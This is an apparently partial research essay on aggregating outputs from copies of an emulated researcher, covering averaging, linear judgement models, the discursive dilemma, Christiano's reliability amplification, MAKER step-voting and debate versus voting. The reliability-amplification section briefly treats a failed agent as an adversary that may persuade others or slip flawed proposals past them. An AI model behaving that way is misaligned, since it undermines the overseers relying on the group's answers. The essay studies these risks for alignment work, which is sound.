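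Averages can hide uncertainty too. An original who puts a method's chances at 60% every day has the same average as one who says 90% on half the days and 30% on the others. The second person probably hasn't settled between two arguments. The laboratory would want to know this, so it should look at the spread of the runs as well as their mean.

### Averaging one person's guesses

Some of the day-to-day variation in a person's answers is noise, and removing it can make the answers more accurate. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging helped more in another group, who made their second guesses three weeks later. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess helped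 about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a guess after three weeks about a third as much.

The delay probably helps because people rely less on their first guess once they have half forgotten it. Fresh runs have no access to one another's answers, so they should be more like guesses made weeks apart than minutes apart.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make the second guess more useful. They had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. First guesses were typically about 131 years off. Half of the students then simply guessed again. The others looked at each first guess, assumed it was wrong, thought of reasons why, and used those reasons to make a different guess.

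| Averaged with the first guess | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | How often the two guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated guess | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| A deliberately different guess | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another student's guess | 7.1 | 17.6% |

The last column explains the gains. Averaging two guesses beats picking one at random only when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, which happened least often when students drew on the same knowledge twice. If an event happened in 1700, guesses of 1720 and 1740 are off by 30 years on average, and so is their mean. Guesses of 1720 and 1690 are off by 15 years on average, but their mean is off by only five.

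The deliberate method made 12 of the 50 students who used it less accurate. Critics also found that the difference between the two groups disappeared under accuracy measures that don't depend on how often people repeat their first answer. Herzog and Hertwig had scored each student by the median gain, which is zero for anyone who repeats more than half of their guesses. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) defended the method in a reply.

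Averaging one person's guesses also has a limit. In a guessing task discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, averaging guesses from ten people removed about 90% of the error of a single guess. As more guesses from one person were averaged, the error seemed to level off at about half that of the person's first guess.

The same limit would apply to perfect copies, because averaging keeps whatever the original always gets wrong. A laboratory that wants fidelity should be happy with that, since those errors belong to the original too. (The experiments measured truth, so they show how much of people's error comes from noise but not whether people prefer their averaged answers.)

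### Formulas that beat the person they copy

Psychologists have also removed a person's noise by replacing the person with a simple formula fitted to their past judgements. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. They rated 861 patients, seeing only each patient's scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted *that psychologist's ratings*, without using the true diagnoses. He then compared both the formula's and the psychologist's judgements with the true diagnoses.

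The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's predictions correlated 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still did better. A formula applies the psychologist's usual weights to every patient, without the lapses that come with fatigue.

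Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists worked even better, at 0.35, and fitting a formula to that average did not improve it (0.33). Averaging had presumably already removed most of the inconsistency that a formula would remove. But it also produced a consensus of 29 people, which a laboratory emulating one person doesn't want.

It is tempting to conclude that the formula captured the psychologist's real policy and discarded the noise around it. In 1979, Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared models of judges with formulas whose weights were random numbers, except that each weight had the right sign. The table gives correlations with the truth in five studies:

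| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

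Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better every time. A model of a person can therefore outperform that person even if all it takes from them is the direction in which each factor counts. So if a combined answer is more accurate than the original researcher's, that isn't evidence that it is still the researcher's answer.

### What a formula loses

A formula also discards judgements that depart from the person's usual pattern for a good reason. Goldberg gives an equation for the net effect. The formula's advantage over the judge, measured as the difference between their correlations with the truth, is

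$$\Delta = G R_e (1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$R_e$ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the truth, and $R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge. $G$ is the correlation between those two sums. $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it is positive when the judge tends to depart from the second sum in the right direction.

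The first term is the gain from consistency and the second is the loss from missing insight. With Goldberg's figures for the typical psychologist ($G$ = 0.68, $R_e$ = 0.46, $R_s$ = 0.77, $C$ = 0.08), the gain is 0.072 and the loss is 0.046. The formula was more accurate overall, but the loss was nearly two thirds as large as the gain.

In later reviews, the formulas mostly outperform the judges. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 judgement tasks and found that models of judges had an average correlation of 0.64 with the truth, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. The models' advantage was smaller when the judges were experienced, perhaps because experts notice things that a weighted sum cannot express.

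Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave people feedback or a chance to learn, since judges rarely get either outside the laboratory. The models did better than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average lead of 0.07. The average lead was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). They did not find clear evidence that expertise made a difference, but the case for replacing people with models is weakest for experts, and the emulated researcher would be an expert.

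Combining runs is less drastic than fitting a formula. A formula averages across different cases, so it would miss the doubt about planted mistakes if that doubt had come up only once. A vote combines judgements of the same case as if they were made on different days, so it keeps an unusual judgement that the original researcher reaches on most days but loses one that occurs to them only on good days.

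### How majorities can contradict themselves

A researcher's views are usually connected, so voting on each one separately can produce a combination that makes no sense.

Suppose the laboratory's rule is to fund a method only if it will scale to stronger models and people can check its outputs. These are the only two conditions, so a method that meets both gets the money. Three perfect copies consider a proposal:

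| | Will it scale? | Can people check its outputs? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every run follows the rule, but the majority answers break it, because most runs accept each condition and most refuse the money. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

Adding more runs does not help. If the original holds each of these three sets of views on a third of days, a large vote will almost certainly return the contradictory set. Long arguments are especially vulnerable to this problem. If a conclusion requires ten premises, and the original accepts each one on 90% of days, independently of the others, it accepts all ten on only about 35% of days. A large vote would therefore accept every premise and reject the conclusion.

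Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They considered rules that turn several people's views on connected statements into one set of views, and set four conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of coherent individual views.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which views.
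- *Systematicity*: whether the group accepts a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
- *Collective rationality*: the resulting views are complete (they accept each statement or its opposite), consistent, and include everything that follows from them.

If there are at least two people, and the statements include two separate claims and their combination, no rule can meet all four conditions.

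The three runs show why. "It will scale", "people can check its outputs" and "do not fund it" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the rule has to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory. Rejecting them is also contradictory, because completeness then forces the rule to accept that the method will not scale, that people cannot check its outputs, and that the laboratory should fund it.

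### Ways out, and what they cost

Each way out gives up one of the four conditions.

The laboratory can have the runs vote only on the premises and work out the conclusion from the results. In the example, it would fund the method. That decision is coherent and comes with reasons, but two of the three runs opposed it, so the laboratory would be acting on a conclusion that the original rejects on most days. The outcome can also depend on how someone happened to divide the argument into premises.

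Voting only on the conclusion gives "do not fund", the original's most common verdict. But the laboratory could not explain that verdict, because most runs reject each possible reason for it. Both methods give up systematicity, since they treat premises and conclusions differently.

Another option is to accept only statements that more than two thirds of runs support. This cannot produce the contradiction above, because if each of the three statements had that much support, at least one run would have to accept all three. But the rule can leave questions unanswered. Here, no statement has the support of more than two thirds of the runs, so the laboratory gets no answer.

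The laboratory can also keep one whole run and ignore the others. This would make one member a dictator in a committee of different people, but it is much less objectionable with perfect copies, because every copy speaks for the original. The views in a single run are consistent, and the original might really have expressed all of them on the same day. But keeping one run removes none of the noise, so the laboratory funds the method a third of the time. Choosing the most typical run doesn't help here, because each pair of runs agrees on exactly one of the three answers, so all the runs are equally typical.

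Reporting the shares avoids the contradiction, which appears only when somebody turns each share into a yes or no. It is consistent to report that 67% of runs expect the method to scale, 67% think people can check its outputs, and 33% would fund it.

Averaged probabilities are coherent for the same reason, but they are easy to misread. Suppose half the runs give the two conditions chances of 90% and 10%, the other half give 10% and 90%, and every run treats the conditions as independent. Each run then puts the chance that both are met at 9%. Someone who saw only the 50% averages and multiplied them would get 25%. The laboratory should therefore average the runs' answers to the final question as well as to the premises.

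### Which version of the person the laboratory wants

Even with perfect copies, people can disagree about whether a combined answer should match what the original researcher would say today, what they typically say, or what they would endorse on reflection.

Suppose the oversight forecast differed in one detail, and the original researcher made the connection to planted mistakes on only three days in ten, but always accepted it once somebody pointed it out. Ten perfect copies would then typically produce seven "yes" answers and three "no" answers, the same split as the flawed emulation in the earlier example.

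| Version of the original | Answer | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | "Yes" on 70% of days, "no" on 30% | One run, picked at random |
| Typical | "Yes" | A large vote, or an average for numbers |
| On reflection | "No" | A fresh run that reads all the arguments |

The best argument for today's answer is that someone who consulted the original in person would also get only one day's opinion, with that day's reasons. The safety argument for copying people also fits a single run best, because it relies on exact imitation, and a majority vote over a thousand imagined days doesn't exactly imitate anyone.

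If the laboratory instead wants to predict what the original will say this afternoon, it should combine runs. When the original's numerical answers vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single perfect copy's answer typically differs from the original's by 14 points, and the average of many copies typically differs by 10.

Those who prefer the typical answer can point out that hardly anyone regards tiredness or a bad mood as part of their opinions. Goldberg quotes researchers who define a judge's policy as the best prediction of what the judge will do, "rather than what he actually does". Others he quotes conclude that people often devise good strategies but apply them inconsistently, so the strategy should replace the person. On this view, averaging shows the original's opinion more clearly than any single day's answer does. Averaging suits routine forecasts, where most of the variation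 is probably noise, but it removes rare insights as well as rare mistakes.

The argument for the reflective answer is that the laboratory consults a particular researcher for that person's judgement, which includes the ability to recognise a good argument that did not come to mind at first. Dennett, for example, later wished he had added a sentence to his answer about robots. If the reflective answer is the goal, it makes sense to collect every argument the runs produce and give the list to fresh runs to consider. At least one of ten perfect copies will almost certainly raise the doubt about planted mistakes, and any fresh copy that reads it will answer "no".

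Reflection has no natural end, since another day's thought might reverse the conclusion again. The fresh runs may also disagree with one another after reading the same list, and the laboratory then has to decide again whether to pick one or take a vote. And a real emulation, unlike a perfect one, might accept an argument merely because it is in the prompt.

For an important question that comes up once, the reflective answer seems the best target, because it can use an insight that the original has only on good days. A laboratory can also investigate why the runs differ by showing each run the others' arguments. If the seven runs that said "yes" change their minds after reading about planted mistakes, they had overlooked the point. If the other three withdraw their doubt, it was probably a passing thought. If neither group changes its answer, the original is undecided, and the laboratory should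 report the split.

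## Voting during long research projects

Each step in a long research project builds on the steps before it, so a laboratory that runs several copies of an emulated researcher has to decide when to combine their work. It can let each copy finish the whole project and combine the results at the end. It can have the copies vote after every step and all continue from the winning result. Or it can run a relay, in which each copy works briefly, records the state of the project and hands over to a new copy.

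### Where drift enters

If each copy works on a separate project, it drifts as far as a single run would, and combining the results doesn't remove the drift the copies share. The finished projects are also hard to compare. If one copy ran an experiment and another reviewed past failures, their results may have nothing in common except a verdict. The laboratory then has to merge long texts or choose among them.

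A vote after every step catches accidents before later work builds on them. But all the copies then continue from the same text, so they share any drift that gets through the vote. Suppose each step moves a copy's forecast by about 2 points in a random direction. After 40 steps, the forecasts of ten separate copies have a standard deviation of about 13 points, and their average is typically off by 4. If the group instead adopts one copy's step each time, for reasons unrelated to the forecast, the group's forecast is typically off by 13. The copies also nearly agree on that forecast, so the laboratory can no longer use disagreement between them to detect the drift.

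A relay keeps every context short, but each new copy starts by reading the record, and a summary can carry drift over to the new copy. If only one copy works at a time, there is also no vote to stop a mistake from entering the record and reaching every later copy.

Whether a laboratory should run separate projects or have copies vote at each step depends on what it wants to avoid losing. Suppose a project has 40 steps, and at each one a copy has a 2% chance of making an error that ruins all the later steps. At one step, the project also needs someone to raise the original researcher's doubt about planted mistakes, and 30% of copies do so.

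| Arrangement | No slips | Doubt present |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 45% | 30% |
| Three separate projects, at least one of them | 83% | 66% |
| Three copies voting at every step | 95% | 22% |

Voting at every step protects best against slips, but it is also the most likely to lose a doubt that appears in only one run. Keeping the projects separate preserves such a doubt more often, but somebody still has to recognise it in the project that contains it.

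Step-by-step votes can also save an unusual argument. Suppose the original's argument has three stages and 60% of copies get each stage right. Only 22% of copies working alone would complete it, so a vote among finished projects would reject it if the other copies reached the opposite verdict. If 11 copies voted at each stage, the majority would complete the argument 43% of the time, and with 101 copies it would do so 94% of the time. If only 40% of copies get each stage right, a majority of 11 would complete it 1.5% of the time, compared with 6% for one copy working alone. As with votes on premises, the outcome depends partly on how somebody divides the work.

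### Reliability amplification

Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016 to fix a weakness in his plan for building a capable system out of many weaker agents. If ten agents each behave badly 1% of the time, and one bad agent can spoil the result, the combination fails about 10% of the time. He wanted a procedure that turns agents that rarely fail into a system of similar ability that fails much less often.

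For a single decision, the procedure is:

1. Sample three agents.
2. Let them talk for a while.
3. Have each agent propose an action.
4. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent can approve as many proposals as it likes.
5. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Christiano treats a failed agent as an adversary. At least two of the three agents are bad with probability of about 3ε², and he accepts that the group will fail in those cases. Exactly one is bad with probability of about 3ε. If the group then chose at random, it would take the bad proposal a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be ε. Any improvement has to come from good agents recognising good proposals. If the bad proposal wins with probability $q$ when exactly one agent is bad, the group fails with probability

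$$3\varepsilon q + 3\varepsilon^2$$

approximately. When ε is 1%, perfect recognition ($q=0$) reduces the failure rate to 0.03%, which is Christiano's best case, a reduction from ε to the order of ε². If the bad proposal still wins one time in ten, the failure rate is about 0.3%.

His example of 99 good answers and one bad one shows why agents must be able to recognise good answers that they did not think of themselves. Suppose each agent picks one of the 100 answers at random. Three agents will almost always give three different answers, and counting identical answers does not show which is bad. The bad answer therefore wins 1% of the time, and adding agents does not help because every answer is equally likely to be picked. If the three agents can recognise good answers, the bad one wins only when at least two of them propose it, which happens 0.03% of the time.

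An emulated researcher could benefit from this in the oversight example. Suppose that once any copy raises the doubt about planted mistakes, all three approve only proposals that include it. At least one of the three copies raises the doubt 66% of the time, so the winning proposal includes it that often. If the copies that missed the doubt also reject it when they see it, the winning proposal includes it only 22% of the time, as in an ordinary majority vote.

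The agents also need roughly equal abilities. A much more capable bad agent could persuade the others or make a proposal with a flaw they cannot see. Copies of one emulation have the same abilities, but some of their positions may be easier to argue than others. The case for trusting a track record appears throughout the literature the model was trained on, so a copy that has lost the original's view may argue more fluently than one that has kept it.

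A commenter objected that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every input, and that it would make failure more likely on questions where most copies fail. Christiano replied that a benign agent, by his definition, has to be benign on all inputs. He treats bad inputs as a separate problem, *security amplification*, which aims to make them harder to find. He proposed breaking each input into pieces so that no copy had to read the whole, but later added that this could not work on its own.

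That reply doesn't help a laboratory whose emulation usually fails to reproduce the original researcher's view on some questions. If 70% of copies miss the doubt, a majority vote of three copies misses it 78% of the time. The oversight question is also the kind of question the laboratory built the emulation to answer, not a rare trick input.

### Following a plan that one copy made

Choosing a step is harder than choosing an answer because the step may belong to a longer plan. Suppose three copies are investigating the oversight method. One proposes collecting mistakes that the weaker model missed in ordinary use, intending to show later that they differ from the planted ones. The others propose extending the track record and interviewing staff. If the first proposal wins, the group is committed to a plan that only one copy has worked out. If that copy later fails, the others will have the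 data but won't know what to do with it.

Christiano saw that this would destroy the group's ability to correct errors in later steps. He therefore asked that the agents be able to do more than agree on the next action. They must also be able to develop a shared version of any private state that one agent could develop, such as a plan and the reasons for it, that serves the same purpose, so that any of them could continue if another failed. He would also accept a system in which any two agents could build such a state, provided the third could settle a later disagreement between them.

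For an emulated researcher, the shared state would probably be a document written by three runs. The plan in it might respond to a doubt that only one run had thought of, and the other two would have to understand that doubt well enough to act on it. Discussion also takes time, and Christiano warned that agents who argue about proposals have less time to think about their own.

### A million steps without an error

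*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses voting at every step, and applies it to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

Each agent made one move. It received a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled agents until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a separate reasoning mode, and completed every move correctly.

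If each answer is right with probability $p$, all wrong answers are the same, and the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the chance of completing $s$ steps without an error is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

The chance of getting every step right is the earlier formula for a majority with a given lead, raised to the power of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on the order of one in a thousand for answers of ordinary length. At exactly that rate, a single copy has almost no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical.

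The same rule is harmful when most copies miss one of the original's views. If 30% of copies raise the original's doubt, the doubt wins 7% of the time with a required lead of three votes and 1.4% of the time with a lead of five. A laboratory that requires larger leads to protect a longer project from slips also makes the doubt less likely to win.

Errors were not perfectly independent even in this puzzle. Two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen steps had no errors in common. In the full task, however, a few steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Discarding long answers would be risky for an emulated researcher, since a run that connects the question to an old paper on another subject may need more words than one that gives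 the standard answer.

### What made the moves checkable

Several features of the puzzle made this possible, and open research lacks nearly all of them:

- The prompt supplied the strategy. In research, the strategy is often what the laboratory wants from the original.
- Each position had one correct next move under that strategy, and a program could check whether two answers were identical. A researcher may have several good next steps, and two copies will describe the same one differently.
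- The experimenters knew the correct moves, so they could measure $p$ before choosing the required lead. To measure how often copies match the original researcher, a laboratory has to ask the original.
- The position of the disks told the next agent everything it needed to know. Nobody can write such a complete description of a half-finished research project.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They distinguish *execution* (carrying out a plan) from *insights* (producing one), and their experiment tested only execution. They suggest that agents could also vote on how to divide a task into parts, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, although multiplication still has a right answer.

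Larger steps don't solve the problem. As a step includes more decisions, two copies are less likely to make all of them identically, and the expected computation needed to reach the required lead grows exponentially. A laboratory could instead count broadly similar steps as the same, but it would have to decide which differences matter. If it groups "test the method on planted mistakes" with "test it on mistakes found in use", the vote can remove the doubt even though no copy rejected it.

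Voting only at important decisions might be more practical. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong et al., 2025) argues that a long text depends on perhaps 5–10% of its tokens and that errors elsewhere do little harm. It recommends spending extra computation on those key tokens. The paper combines earlier findings and contains no new experiment, and a key token in a text is only loosely similar to a key decision in a project. It also acknowledges having no way to predict whether a task's errors will vary between samples or recur. Copies may share errors on the same important decisions that voting is meant to protect.

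A laboratory could have the copies vote on routine work, such as calculations, code and whether a source contains a certain claim, and keep several lines of investigation open where the project could go in different directions. This takes more resources, but the copies don't have to agree on a strategy halfway through.

### What a relay has to pass on

MAKER combined voting with a relay, in which each agent continued from a position that an earlier agent had written down. Agents voted on both the move and the written position, which prevented a correct move from being passed on with a wrong record. A research relay needs similar protection, and its records are much easier to get wrong.

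Suppose the first record includes the doubt about planted mistakes, and each copy has a 90% chance of including it in the next record. The doubt then has a 48% chance of surviving seven handovers. If three copies independently write each record and the laboratory keeps every doubt that any of them mentions, the chance rises to 99%. If the laboratory keeps only the doubts that at least two copies mention, the chance is 82%.

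Keeping everything the copies write also keeps their errors. If each of the three copies adds a false claim 10% of the time, at least one does so at 27% of handovers, and errors accumulate in the record. Keeping reservations on a separate list, with their sources, therefore seems sensible, so that a later copy can check the original's papers instead of trusting the record. Each new copy should receive those papers again anyway, since the record contains an earlier copy's work and may have lost the original's way of thinking.

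### Whether the copies should talk

Christiano's agents talk before they vote, which could allow one copy to point out a mistake that the others missed. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested how much such conversations add. Five copies of a model answered a question separately. The researchers either took a vote immediately or first let the copies revise their answers over several rounds after reading one another's. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions:

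| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies, immediate vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five copies, best of nine debate formats | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five copies, five rounds in which all read all | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The immediate vote did better on average than any form of debate, and longer debates tended to do worse than shorter ones. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% with a vote and 67% after five rounds of debate in which every copy read every answer. A larger Qwen model did about as well with an immediate vote as with the best debates.

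Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each copy treats the others' answers as evidence and adds them to a running count. Suppose a copy starts with counts of 3 for "no" and 7 for "yes", so it answers "no" with probability 0.3. It then reads five answers, each of which is "no" with the same probability. On average, 1.5 of them are "no", and the copy's new probability is 4.5/15, which is still 0.3. A particular debate may move it up or down, but the expected change is zero. (Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.)

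This model assumes that copies count answers without judging the arguments behind them, so it cannot prove that arguing is useless. But in the experiments, the average accuracy of individual copies stayed nearly flat across rounds, as the model predicts.

Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even if it leaves each copy's accuracy unchanged. Suppose five copies are each independently right 60% of the time. If they vote immediately, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they talk first and all adopt the most persuasive copy's answer, each is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is now right only 60% of the time too, because all five votes repeat one copy's answer. Discussion can correct one copy's mistake, but it can also spread another's, and afterwards the laboratory cannot tell whether the copies reached the same answer separately or one persuaded the rest. *On the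 Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) excludes general debate from its main error-correction model because messages in a debate can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

Debate helped in some cases. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different professional roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and a vote scored 82.4%. But on grade-school mathematics, copies with assigned roles scored 93.7% with a vote and at most 89.0% with debate. All these results measure how often the answers were correct, not how closely the copies resembled a person.

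The researchers also tried to improve debate. In one version, a copy that reached the correct answer kept it for the rest of the conversation. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic from 50% to 68%, but it required knowing the correct answer. For an emulated researcher, the original could meet that requirement by confirming a view when it first appeared. More practical versions encouraged copies to keep or adopt the majority's answer. These improved on ordinary debate but did not beat an immediate vote on average. They would also put more pressure on a minority of copies that had kept the original's doubt.

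### Where conversations between copies end up

Long conversations may also change how the copies think and write. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of one model and some between different models. The researchers computed an embedding of each reply and subtracted the topic's average embedding.

Debates between two copies of a model began in a similar region for every model, then moved towards a region typical of that model, which the researchers call an *attractor*. Debates with neutral roles instead of assigned sides showed a similar pattern, as did some debates repeated with different random seeds. Copies of one emulation that talk at length may therefore drift together towards their base model's habits, which would add to their shared error.

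When different models talked to each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than in their separate debates. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partner's usual region, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Claude Haiku's partners also commented more on the conversation itself. In a group of emulations built on different models, the one whose base model is hardest to move could therefore have the most influence, whether or not it is the most faithful.

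Some copies' opinions became more neutral, and some GPT copies that had to oppose a proposal came to support it, but Grok's position stayed strong throughout. The experiment did not emulate particular people, and its main measure mixes style with content, so it shows only that conversation can cause shared drift. The paper also cites Baltaji and colleagues, who found that telling agents to debate made their assigned personas less stable.

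Fresh copies can read a list of the runs' arguments, as suggested earlier for finding the original's reflective answer. This keeps much of the benefit of discussion. The list should leave out how many copies made each argument, and each fresh copy should respond on its own. These responses are not independent of the first answers, so the laboratory should count them separately and leave the first answers unchanged.
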